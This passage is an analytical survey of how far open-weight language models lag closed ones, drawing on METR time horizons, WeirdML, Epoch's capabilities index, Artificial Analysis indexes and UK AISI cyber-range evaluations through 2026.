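METR's testing choices could have made the open models look weaker than they were. It spent about one working day per model on elicitation, which means adjusting the scaffold and prompts until a model performs at its best. This was less time than it had spent on some earlier models, and METR acknowledged that the models might perform much better with another scaffold. The token budget was 8 million per run for the two R1 models and 2 million for the other four. METR expected a larger budget to help only Qwen2.5-72B substantially, but the hosting service was too unreliable to run that model for longer.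 Its measured horizon of 5.2 minutes is therefore the most likely of the six to be too low.

METR's change of evaluation software gives a rough idea of how much the set-up can affect a measured horizon. On its old tasks, METR measured 9.2 minutes for GPT-4o in one system and 6.0 in the other, about a third less. If a poor set-up had shortened the DeepSeek models' horizons by a third, then with a better one R1 would have matched o1, and R1-0528 would have reached about 47 minutes, still only half of o3's horizon. Weak elicitation could therefore explain all of the smallest gap and a good part of the larger ones, but it would have to be far worse than this to explain a threefold difference.

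METR's data file records the same agent program for the six open models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so comparing them avoids some of the problem. In that program, V3-0324 had a horizon of 23 minutes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a month earlier, had a horizon of 54 minutes. The program may still have suited one model better than the other.

### Small models beside larger ones from the same developer

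A comparison of DeepSeek with OpenAI doesn't separate the effects of size, openness, money and skill. Comparing two models from the same developer removes some of these differences. The best-known pair is o4-mini and o3, which OpenAI released on the same day in April 2025.

| Smaller or cheaper model | Horizon in minutes, suite 1.0 (95% interval) | Larger model | Horizon in minutes, suite 1.0 (95% interval) | Ratio |
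|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 78 (35–152) | o3 (April 2025) | 92 (46–169) | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 75 (38–132) | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 86 (44–144) | 1.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 45 (roughly 23–90) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 (68–281) | 3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 122 (59–252) | Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 114 (56–215) | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 122 (59–252) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 (110–1,268) | 2.4 |

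o4-mini came very close to o3. Their intervals cover almost the same range, and their average scores on the suite were 64% and 65%. Anthropic's Sonnet models, its cheaper line, also stayed close to the Opus models of the same months, and Sonnet 4.5 was slightly ahead of Opus 4.1. Two months later Opus 4.5 opened a much larger lead, although its size depends on the software: when METR ran the old tasks in its new system, the horizons were 164 and 270 minutes, a ratio of 1.6.

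Neither company has disclosed parameter counts for these closed models, so it is uncertain how much smaller they are. The name "mini" and a lower price suggest fewer active parameters, but a cheaper model can also be newer. o4-mini is numbered a generation after o3, and better training may have made up for a smaller size. Sonnet 4.5 also came out after Opus 4.1.

Only gpt-oss-120b has a published size, and its horizon was a third as long as GPT-5's. Its horizon was also much shorter than that of o4-mini, which was four months older. OpenAI made all three, so being trained by a leading company is not enough to give a small model a long horizon. OpenAI may have put less effort into a model it meant to give away, or 5.1 billion active parameters may have been too few, but we can't tell which from a single pair of models.

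Parameter counts nonetheless predict the 2025 horizons poorly. gpt-oss-120b has about a sixth of R1-0528's total parameters and a seventh of its active ones, yet METR measured a longer horizon for it. Kimi K2 Thinking has nine times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, but its horizon was only 13 minutes longer. The intervals are too wide to rank these three models with confidence, but they make a strong effect of size alone unlikely.

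All of these pairs date from when the best horizons were between one and five hours. METR's public log lists no later model sold as a small version of a flagship, so it is unknown whether small models stayed as close once frontier horizons passed ten hours.

### No open model since November 2025

METR added Kimi K2 Thinking to its chart on 19 November 2025, according to its public log. Between then and 8 May 2026 it added eight more models, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Mythos Preview, all of them closed. METR also names three recent models that still lacked a horizon, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, which are also closed.

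The last model in the record, Kimi K2 Thinking, was at least a strong one. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated it in November 2025 and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

METR does not promise to evaluate every model. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR prioritises those that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, which favours the most capable models. For an open model, METR must also find a suitable host first. The absence of newer open models from the chart therefore does not show that METR tested them and found them weak.

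The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues covers public models relevant to the speed of AI research. Faisal reports a horizon of about a working week from it, but that figure is for GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, so it does not fill the gap. The research group Epoch AI takes the figures in its *METR Time Horizons* directly from METR, so that is not a second source either.

Extrapolating the earlier trend is of limited use. The measured horizon of open models slightly more than doubled from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to K2 Thinking in November. Another year of growth at that rate would give about two and a half hours in November 2026, while starting the trend from Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024 gives about eight hours. Both figures are well short of a working week, but they differ by a factor of about three, and neither accounts for what Moonshot and others did differently in 2026.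 A measured horizon for Kimi K3 would be more informative than any such extrapolation.

METR has measured even fewer models that most people would call small. The smallest of the eight open models has 72 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Muse Glimmer or Qwen3.8-27B. The only smaller model on METR's list is GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI published in 2019. METR's data therefore don't show how long a task a current laptop model can finish.

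### WeirdML as a second series

WeirdML is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine learning problems. In one, a model receives 1,000 clouds of 512 points each. Some of the points in each cloud trace a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest are noise. The model must write a program that learns to tell the shapes apart within two minutes on a single graphics processor. *WeirdML Time Horizons* (2026) converts the results into horizons, as METR does.

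The benchmark's author could not afford to time people, so four language models estimated the human times: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4. Each model read the task description, a specification of the tools a person would have, and samples of AI-written code with their scores. It then estimated how long a median AI researcher without AI help would need to reach scores of 25%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95%. A run counts as a success or failure at each of these thresholds, and the fitted curve relates those outcomes to the estimated times.

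The four models' estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The author had privately estimated the times for three tasks beforehand, and these estimates were a third of the models' at the 25% threshold and an eighth at the 95% threshold. Adjusting all the times to match would cut the horizons to between an eighth and a third of their original length. o4-mini's horizon would fall from 8.4 hours to between one and three hours, which is compatible with METR's 78 minutes, though the author suspects that the general agreement with METR is a coincidence. The doubling time is less sensitive to the adjustment, rising from 4.8 months to 5.7 months.

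| Model | Released | WeirdML horizon in hours, unadjusted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 0.4 (0.1–0.9) |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.1 (0.3–2.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.9 (1.0–3.5) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6.2 (4.2–10.5) |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 8.4 (5.8–13.6) |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 11.8 (7.2–18.9) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 14.5 (8.6–24.1) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 22.3 (14.4–36.2) |
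| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 30.6 (18.3–54.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 37.7 (21.6–62.4) |

The list consists of models that each held the best result in turn, and none of them is open. This suggests that no open model led on WeirdML at any point up to February 2026, but it does not show how far behind open models were. The author has published the code and the estimated times, so anyone with an open model's WeirdML runs could calculate its horizon in the same way.

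The list is more useful for small closed models. It includes o4-mini but not o3, which came out the same day, so the smaller model was probably at least as good as the larger one on these problems. Two months later, o3-pro had a horizon 1.4 times that of o4-mini. This ratio may be too high, because the models seem to overestimate human times most at the highest scores, which stronger models reach more often.

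WeirdML also tests a different kind of work from METR's longer tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that models on WeirdML have no access to external tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. A problem might take a person a day because the right idea is hard to find, but a model that has the idea can solve it with one short program. GPT-5's measured horizons were shorter at high score thresholds than at low ones, so tasks with the same estimated human time were not equally hard for the model. A small model that is good at finding ideas could do well on WeirdML and still fail at terminal tasks that take hundreds of dependent steps. The strong result for o4-mini is therefore better evidence about hard problems with short solutions than about sustained agentic work.

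## How to turn a performance gap into months of lag

In METR's 2025 measurements, the best closed model typically had a horizon two to three times as long as the best open model's. Scores on short tests are percentages or index points, which aren't directly comparable to a ratio of horizons. Converting both to a lag in months makes them comparable. Most of the debate about open models already uses this unit, but estimates for 2026 range from about six weeks to ten months.

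### Starting and stopping the clock

The threshold method measures the time between the day a closed model first reaches a given score, such as 50% on a benchmark, and the day an open model does. Repeating this at every five percentage points gives several lags from one benchmark.

A time horizon can serve as the score. METR gave the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a horizon of 29 minutes. The first open model in METR's data to pass it was DeepSeek-R1-0528, with 31 minutes. Sonnet came out on 22 October 2024 and R1-0528 on 28 May 2025, so the lag was 218 days, or about seven months.

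Other thresholds give other lags. The table applies the method to METR's original task suite, with release dates from Epoch AI.

| Horizon to reach | First closed model | First open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | o1-preview (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 4.3 |
| 25 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 3.0 |
| 29 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | DeepSeek-R1-0528 (May 2025) | 7.2 |
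| 35 minutes | o1 (December 2024) | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 7.6 |
| 50 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 8.4 |

The lag more than doubles between horizons of 25 and 29 minutes because DeepSeek-R1's measured horizon was 27 minutes. That is two minutes short of Sonnet's level, a gap far smaller than the margin of error. If METR had measured R1 at 30 minutes, the lag at Sonnet's level would have been three months, so a single crossing is weak evidence of the lag.

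scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes ways to soften this problem. An analyst can date the lag from the closed model just below the open one, from the closed model just above it, or from trend lines fitted to both groups. R1-0528 falls between Sonnet and o1, which puts its lag between 5.3 and 7.2 months. Trend lines are less sensitive to individual releases, but they can hide a real change of pace.

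### Looking backward and looking forward

All of these lags are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago frontier models performed as well as open models do now. A forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long open models will take to reach today's frontier.

Backward-looking and forward-looking estimates of lag can differ a lot. For Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, scaling01 estimated a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The forward-looking estimate was 11 months, with a range of 8.7 to 14.4. This was the time from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, to the date when the trend for Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's estimated score.

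Some lags have no recorded end yet. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini passed a horizon of 60 minutes in April 2025, but METR has not yet recorded an open model that did so, because it has published no horizon for one newer than Kimi K2 Thinking. These unfinished lags can distort a trend if an analyst dates each lag by the closed model's release. Recent lags then look short, because only the short ones have ended. Dating each lag by the open model's release avoids this.

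The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Customers could already use the model through Moonshot's service on 23 October, when it was 52 days behind.

### From months to task length

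Suppose the frontier horizon doubles every d months, and the best open model has the horizon that the frontier had L months ago. In those L months the frontier horizon doubled L/d times, so

ratio of horizons = 2^(L/d).

The lag in months is L = d × log₂(ratio), where d is the doubling time in months. The same lag therefore means a larger ratio when the doubling time is shorter. The table uses METR's original doubling time of seven months and the 3.6 months that Faisal reported in November 2026.

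| Lag in months | Ratio if horizons double every 7 months | Ratio if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 6.9 |

If an open developer had stayed exactly seven months behind as the frontier's doubling sped up, its horizon would have fallen from half of the frontier's to about a quarter. With the slower doubling and a frontier horizon of two hours, the open model can manage one-hour tasks. With the faster doubling and a frontier horizon of 40 hours, it can manage tasks of about ten hours, so the gap grows from one hour to about 30.

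The lag in months can also shrink while the relative performance gap stays the same. If closed models kept a threefold lead in horizon while the doubling time fell from 7 to 3.6 months, the lag would shrink from about 11 months to 6. That drop could be misread as open models catching up, even though closed models could still finish tasks three times as long.

R1-0528 gives a rough check on the formula. Its lag was about seven months, and o3's horizon was 3 times as long as R1-0528's. With a doubling time of seven months, the formula predicts a ratio of 2.0. With METR's later figure of 165 days for models released since 2023, it predicts 2.5. The gap between 2.5 and 3 is well within the error of the two horizons.

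The formula can turn a lag on short questions into a ratio of horizons only if the lag is the same on long tasks, which is not yet known.

### Estimates from many benchmarks

A May 2026 study applied the threshold method to 17 benchmarks, which yielded about 110 data points. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks, whose questions are not openly available, and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. Both lags were smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and have grown since.

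The private group included METR's time horizons, WeirdML, the FrontierMath problem sets and the ARC-AGI puzzles. The public group included Terminal-Bench and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the same pair of models accounted for several thresholds on one benchmark, the researchers counted the pair once. They also dropped a data point if an untested model would probably have reached the threshold first. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgments. The researchers overruled some, always to keep a data point it had rejected.

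The two groups share no benchmarks, so the similar trend in both is some evidence that the lag grew after January 2025. The size of the lag is less certain. Many of the older scores came from the developers, and the groups also differ in subject. For example, all three benchmarks that the researchers classed as reasoning tests were private, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of privacy from that of question type.

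Epoch AI estimates the lag from a combined scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50%. Each benchmark also has a slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI fits all these values together, so a model can have an ECI without results on every benchmark.

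In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, since January 2023. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) repeated the analysis for January to May 2026 and found a lag of four months, or 8 points. The increase is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind, since the earlier figure averages almost three years and the later one only five months.

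Edwards and Emberson's rule for a tie matters more. For each day in the period, they took the best open model and found the latest date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. The open model counted as tied if it came out ahead in at least 5% of their resampled estimates, a rule that many slightly weaker models can meet. When they instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

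Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, illustrates the stricter comparison. Epoch AI gave it an ECI of 151.6. The first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out five months earlier. But the range for K2.6 ran from 148 to 159, so the looser rule could also match it with closed models released after Gemini 3 Pro.

The lag also varies by subject. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a version of the index limited to cybersecurity and found that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

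### Whether open models are catching up

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most optimistic trend. It divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. In the era of reasoning models, R1-0528 passed o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

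The result rests on only three eras and depends on the choice of tests. On the index Raschka used, the first version of R1 already matched closed models from 130 days earlier, when OpenAI released o1-preview. If the catch-up time in the reasoning era was 4.3 months rather than 8.5, open models have not got faster at catching up since.

Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, shows that a single index can mislead. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not trust this result and repeated the analysis on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. The average lag across them had stayed flat at just under five months. The lag on coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other measures had grown moderately. On 3 December itself, Raschka found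 the best open model 93 days behind.

The same model can have a different lag on each index. For Kimi K3, scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index, compared with the 4.4 to 5.3 months on ECI. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Intelligence Index at the time, and K3 was strong at those. It was weaker on FrontierMath, where it trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Raschka used a third index and found a lag of 95 days for K3.

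### Where Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks

Press reports conflict on how well K3.1 Pro performs. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, gives it 55 points on the Intelligence Index and fourth place overall. 송 (2026), in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*, puts it two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. But EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives it a score of 46 to 47, which is 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models.

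The scores come from different versions of the index. K3.1 Pro scored 55 on version 4.3. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5, on which K3.1 Pro scores 46, GPT-6 Astra scores 57 and Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 58. The open model's gap to the leader grew from 3 points to 12, although none of the models had changed.

EconoTimes combines K3.1 Pro's new score with its old rank. Six closed models score 50 or more on version 5, so K3.1 Pro can rank no higher than seventh. EconoTimes also writes that the model reached the level of a closed one "within 93 days", but 29 of those days came after Moonshot published the weights.

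A separate ranking, Agent Arena, uses more than 17,500 sessions in which people gave agents real, long-running tasks. K3.1 Pro came first among open models and 13th overall, according to 凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026).

Point gaps from different versions of the Intelligence Index cannot be combined into a trend. Kimi K2.6 scored 54 in April, six points behind GPT-5.5 (Artificial Analysis, *Recent open weights model launches*, 2026). Its stronger successor, K3, scored 44 on version 4.3 because the tests had become harder. Artificial Analysis therefore launched a Progress Index alongside version 5 to track models over time on one scale. Raschka's lags come from the Progress Index.

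| Open model | Lag on the Progress Index when the weights came out, in days |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

K3.1 Pro scored 337 on this index, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. Claude Fable 5.2 led on 3 December with 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323. The lags at release show no steady trend. K3.1 Pro's lag is short partly because it came out soon after a closed model of the same level.

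The gap also depends on whether a model counts as open before its weights are available. When Artificial Analysis published version 5, Moonshot had announced K3.1 Pro but not yet released its weights. The best models anyone could download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32. They were behind Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, and 26 points behind the leader.

### Whether public tests flatter open models

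The May study found that open models were, on average, about four months further behind on private tests than on public ones. One explanation is contamination, where a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. The model can then recall answers it could not have worked out. Developers may not intend this, since public questions spread across the web and filtering them out takes effort.

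Another explanation is that developers train towards known tests. Cloutier and colleagues point out that a developer can build practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark and use them in reinforcement learning. The model does not memorise answers, and some of what it learns may be useful elsewhere, but its score rises more than its general ability. In their own tests, K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5, yet they still preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products, so the preference does not reflect the models alone.

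Both practices widen the public–private difference only if open developers engage in them more than closed developers do. Closed developers have the same incentives, and some private tests were not fully hidden from them. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, and developers of closed models may have seen ARC-AGI questions when testers submitted them through the companies' own services. If that raised the closed models' scores, the lag estimated from those private tests is too long.

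The gap quadrupled in version 5 of the Intelligence Index, which is now 60% private questions or held-out answers, but much of the increase comes from two tests that Artificial Analysis does not describe as private. K3.1 Pro trails Opus 5.5 by 31 percentage points on HLE-Diamond and by 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science. Weighted by their shares of the index, these tests contribute nearly 7 of the 12 points. K3.1 Pro's weakness in science and expert knowledge may therefore explain more of the gap than contamination does.

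The results on Humanity's Last Exam and its refined version, HLE-Diamond, are more suggestive of contamination. On the original exam, K3.1 Pro scored 52% and Opus 5.5 scored 61%, according to Franzen. On HLE-Diamond, K3.1 Pro fell to 37% while Opus rose to 68%. A model that had memorised faulty answers would lose credit once the examiners removed or corrected them. But HLE-Diamond also has a different mix of questions, half of them about knowledge, so the drop does not prove contamination.

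Hosting problems could make private tests understate open models' abilities. To keep their questions secret, WeirdML and Epoch AI's FrontierMath test open models through outside hosts, as METR does, and a faulty host can lower the scores. Under the formula, a poor set-up that shortened an open model's horizon by a third would add about two months to the lag at a doubling time of 3.6 months, and about four at seven months. That could account for much of the public–private difference, but nobody has shown that hosts typically do this much damage. Bad hosting also cannot explain K3.1 Pro's first results on version 5, because only Moonshot had the weights then.

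Uneven benchmark coverage also makes the lag look longer. If a private benchmark skips the first open model that could have passed a threshold, the measured lag keeps growing until the benchmark tests another one that passes. The May study tried to remove such cases, but this required guessing how untested models would have done.

Measurement error also favours closed models, because benchmarks usually test more of them. The first model past a threshold is often one whose measured score happened to be too high. Suppose a benchmark tests six equally able closed models and two equally able open ones, with independent errors of the same size. On average, the best closed result will be 1.27 standard deviations above the models' true ability, and the best open result only 0.56. The closed models will therefore appear to cross thresholds earlier than their true ability warrants. Errors shared by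 all the models, such as those from an unusually hard set of tasks, do not create this advantage.

Public scores probably understate open models' lag, since contamination and training towards tests are easy, and the HLE results are consistent with both. But flaws in the private tests make the lag look longer, so the four-month difference is better read as an upper estimate of the understatement than as a correction to add to every public result.

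Unreleased models affect lag estimates from both public and private tests. Edwards and Emberson note that their estimate is probably too low whenever closed developers hold back their best models. GPT-4, for example, finished training 218 days before its release, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate that up to 114 days passed between the end of Claude Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5. Ergo was 175 days behind Fable 5 when Ergo's weights were released. If Anthropic had a model of Fable 5's level 114 days before it released Fable 5, Ergo was 289 days, or nine and a half months, behind what Anthropic could do. A fair comparison would also count from the end of Ergo's training, which would shorten the lag.

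## How to check whether a short-test score predicts long-task work

One way to check whether open models trail closed models by as much on long tasks as on short ones is to pair open and closed models that have the same short-task score and compare their results on long tasks. If short-task scores capture everything that long tasks require, the open model should win in about half of the pairs. If it loses in most of them, open models have a weakness on long tasks that short tests miss. Replacing the open models with small ones tests for the effect of size in the same way.

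Matching models by short-test score is never exact, because every score contains some luck. If open models are weaker on average, an open model that ties with a strong closed one probably scored a little above its true ability. It would then tend to lose on long tasks even if their length made no difference. Combining many questions into each score reduces this bias. The long test must also be one that both models sometimes pass and sometimes fail.

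### Pairs with known time horizons

Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's o4-mini score almost the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), at 145.1 and 144.9, though the index measures general ability rather than short tasks alone. In Epoch AI's copy of METR's data, K2 Thinking has a time horizon of 54 minutes (interval 25 to 98) and o4-mini has one of 77 minutes (interval 35 to 151). These figures differ from METR's own by up to four minutes.

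The closed model's horizon is 1.4 times as long, but this is weak evidence that it is more able. If the errors in the two horizons were independent, two equally able models would differ by at least this much about half of the time. The real chance is somewhat lower, because much of the error in METR's estimates is shared across models. Also, o4-mini's ECI score is for high reasoning effort, while its 77-minute horizon is for medium effort, so its horizon at high effort may be longer.

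This comparison tests openness rather than small size. Epoch AI estimates that o4-mini has 10 to 30 billion active parameters, compared with 32.6 billion for K2 Thinking, so the closed model is probably smaller.

Three more pairs come from matching each open model with the closed model that scores nearest to it on the index and keeping only the pairs less than one point apart.

| Open model | ECI | Horizon in minutes (95% interval) | Closed model | ECI | Horizon in minutes (95% interval) | Ratio |
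|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 125.3 | 2.2 (0.9–4.8) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 5.4 (2.5–9.7) | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 129.3 | 5.2 (2.4–10) | GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.8 | 9.2 (4.2–18) | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 141.7 | 31 (13–64) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.6 | 56 (29–93) | 1.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 145.1 | 54 (25–98) | o4-mini | 144.9 | 77 (35–151) | 1.4 |

The closed model has the longer horizon in all four pairs, by a factor of 1.8 on average. If openness made no difference, this would happen about one time in sixteen. In the next closest pair, the open model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, scores 1.3 points higher than the closed model, o1-preview, and has a slightly longer horizon (23 minutes, compared with 22).

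Errors in the index are probably too small to explain the gap in the two most recent pairs. The leading ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, and METR's horizons for models released since 2023 doubled every 165 days on the same suite, so one doubling of the horizon corresponds to about seven ECI points. An error of two points, typical for these recent models, would change the expected horizon by only about a fifth. The two Qwen pairs are much weaker evidence because their index scores are uncertain by ten points or more, and their horizons lie mostly in the range where tasks barely get harder as they get longer.

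Closed models with equal scores can differ even more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro both score about 146, but their horizons are 122 and 39 minutes. The open models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b both score between 139 and 140 and have horizons of 27 and 42 minutes. ECI therefore predicts horizons only roughly, for both open and closed models. METR's difficulties with outside hosts and limited time to adjust the scaffold could also explain part of the open models' shortfall.

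### Exam questions and agentic tasks

CAISI's evaluation of K2 Thinking allows a similar comparison on more specific tests. CAISI tested K2 Thinking, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on both exam-style questions and tasks in which an agent uses tools.

| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.3% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| GPQA (science) | 83.8% | 86.9% | 78.8% |
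| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1% | 91.8% | 82.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 56.2% | 63.0% | 66.7% |
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 50.5% | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 40.0% | 73.5% | 46.9% |

K2 Thinking nearly ties with GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro but trails it by more than 33 points on Cybench. Most of the models CAISI tested score close to 90% on MMLU-Pro, so the near tie is less informative than it looks. The comparison with Opus 4, an older closed model, is more informative. K2 Thinking beats Opus 4 on science and mathematics, by 11 points in mathematics, but loses to it on all three agentic tests.

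Openness alone does not explain the pattern. The open model gpt-oss scored below K2 Thinking on every set of exam questions, but it scored 49.5% on Cybench, above K2 Thinking. Opus 4 and GPT-5 are both closed, and their Cybench scores differ by almost 27 points. These agentic tasks also differ from exam questions in subject and tool use, so the scores cannot isolate the effect of task length.

### Seventy narrow tasks and one long one

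The UK government's AI Security Institute used short tasks and a long task that match more closely, since all of them are about cybersecurity. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models.

The short part consists of 70 narrow tasks that each test a specific skill. Of these, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

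The long part is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model must attack from start to finish without help. The range, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a path of 32 steps. The AI Security Institute estimates that an expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and the main measure was the average number of steps it completed. In its April post, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute explained that it built ranges because even its expert-level tasks test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack requires dozens of steps across several machines.

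On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February, at all four difficulty levels. It therefore lagged them by four months. On the range, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and stalled there, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps.

DeepSeek V4-Pro showed a larger difference. It matched the five-month-old Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks. On the range it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and not among the best closed models at hacking even when new. V4-Pro therefore lagged the best closed models by at least seven months on the range. The institute found broadly the same results on its other ranges.

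So both models fell further behind on the long task than on the short ones. Contamination probably doesn't explain this, because the institute supplied both tests. But the difference for GLM-5.2 is less precise than the figures in months suggest. The institute's April list of closed models run on the range includes none released between Opus 4.5 in November and the February models. A model that fell slightly short of Opus 4.6 would therefore be matched with Opus 4.5, which would increase its lag from four months to nearly seven.

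The institute treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also did little to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It warns against drawing conclusions about abilities outside cybersecurity.

The most important caveat is that the count of completed steps does not show why a model stalled. The model may lack the skill for a particular step, or it may be unable to keep a long plan going, and only the second is a weakness in long work as such. One way to separate them would be to start the model at the step where it stalled, with all the earlier work correctly done. If it still failed, it would lack the skill, but if it succeeded, the stall would have come from the length of the task or the consequences of the model's own earlier actions.

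GLM-5.2 kept up with a stronger model for eleven steps and then stopped. This fits a missing skill slightly better than a gradual loss of direction, which would more likely have made it fall behind earlier. The evidence is only a hint, because the curves are averages over ten runs. Closed models' results can be ambiguous in the same way. Mythos Preview failed a range about industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability with industrial systems.

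The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, 100 million tokens on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro had the lowest price and the largest extra lag on the long task, but two open models are too few to show that price and extra lag are related.

### Kimi K3 on the same range

The institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together later in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts the model well ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models.

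| Model | Weights | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full completions in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Closed | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Open | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Open | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable US models tested by July 2026 | Closed | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

GPT-5.5, a closed model from April, completed the range in two of ten runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). With so few runs, K3's single success is not clearly worse than two or three. A difference between one success and seven would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

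K3 averaged 17 steps on this 20-hour task, which puts it between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, released about five and three months before K3. Its lag on the task was therefore three to five months. That is no longer than the 4.4 to 5.3 months that scaling01 calculated for K3 on ECI, so K3 does not repeat the pattern of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro.

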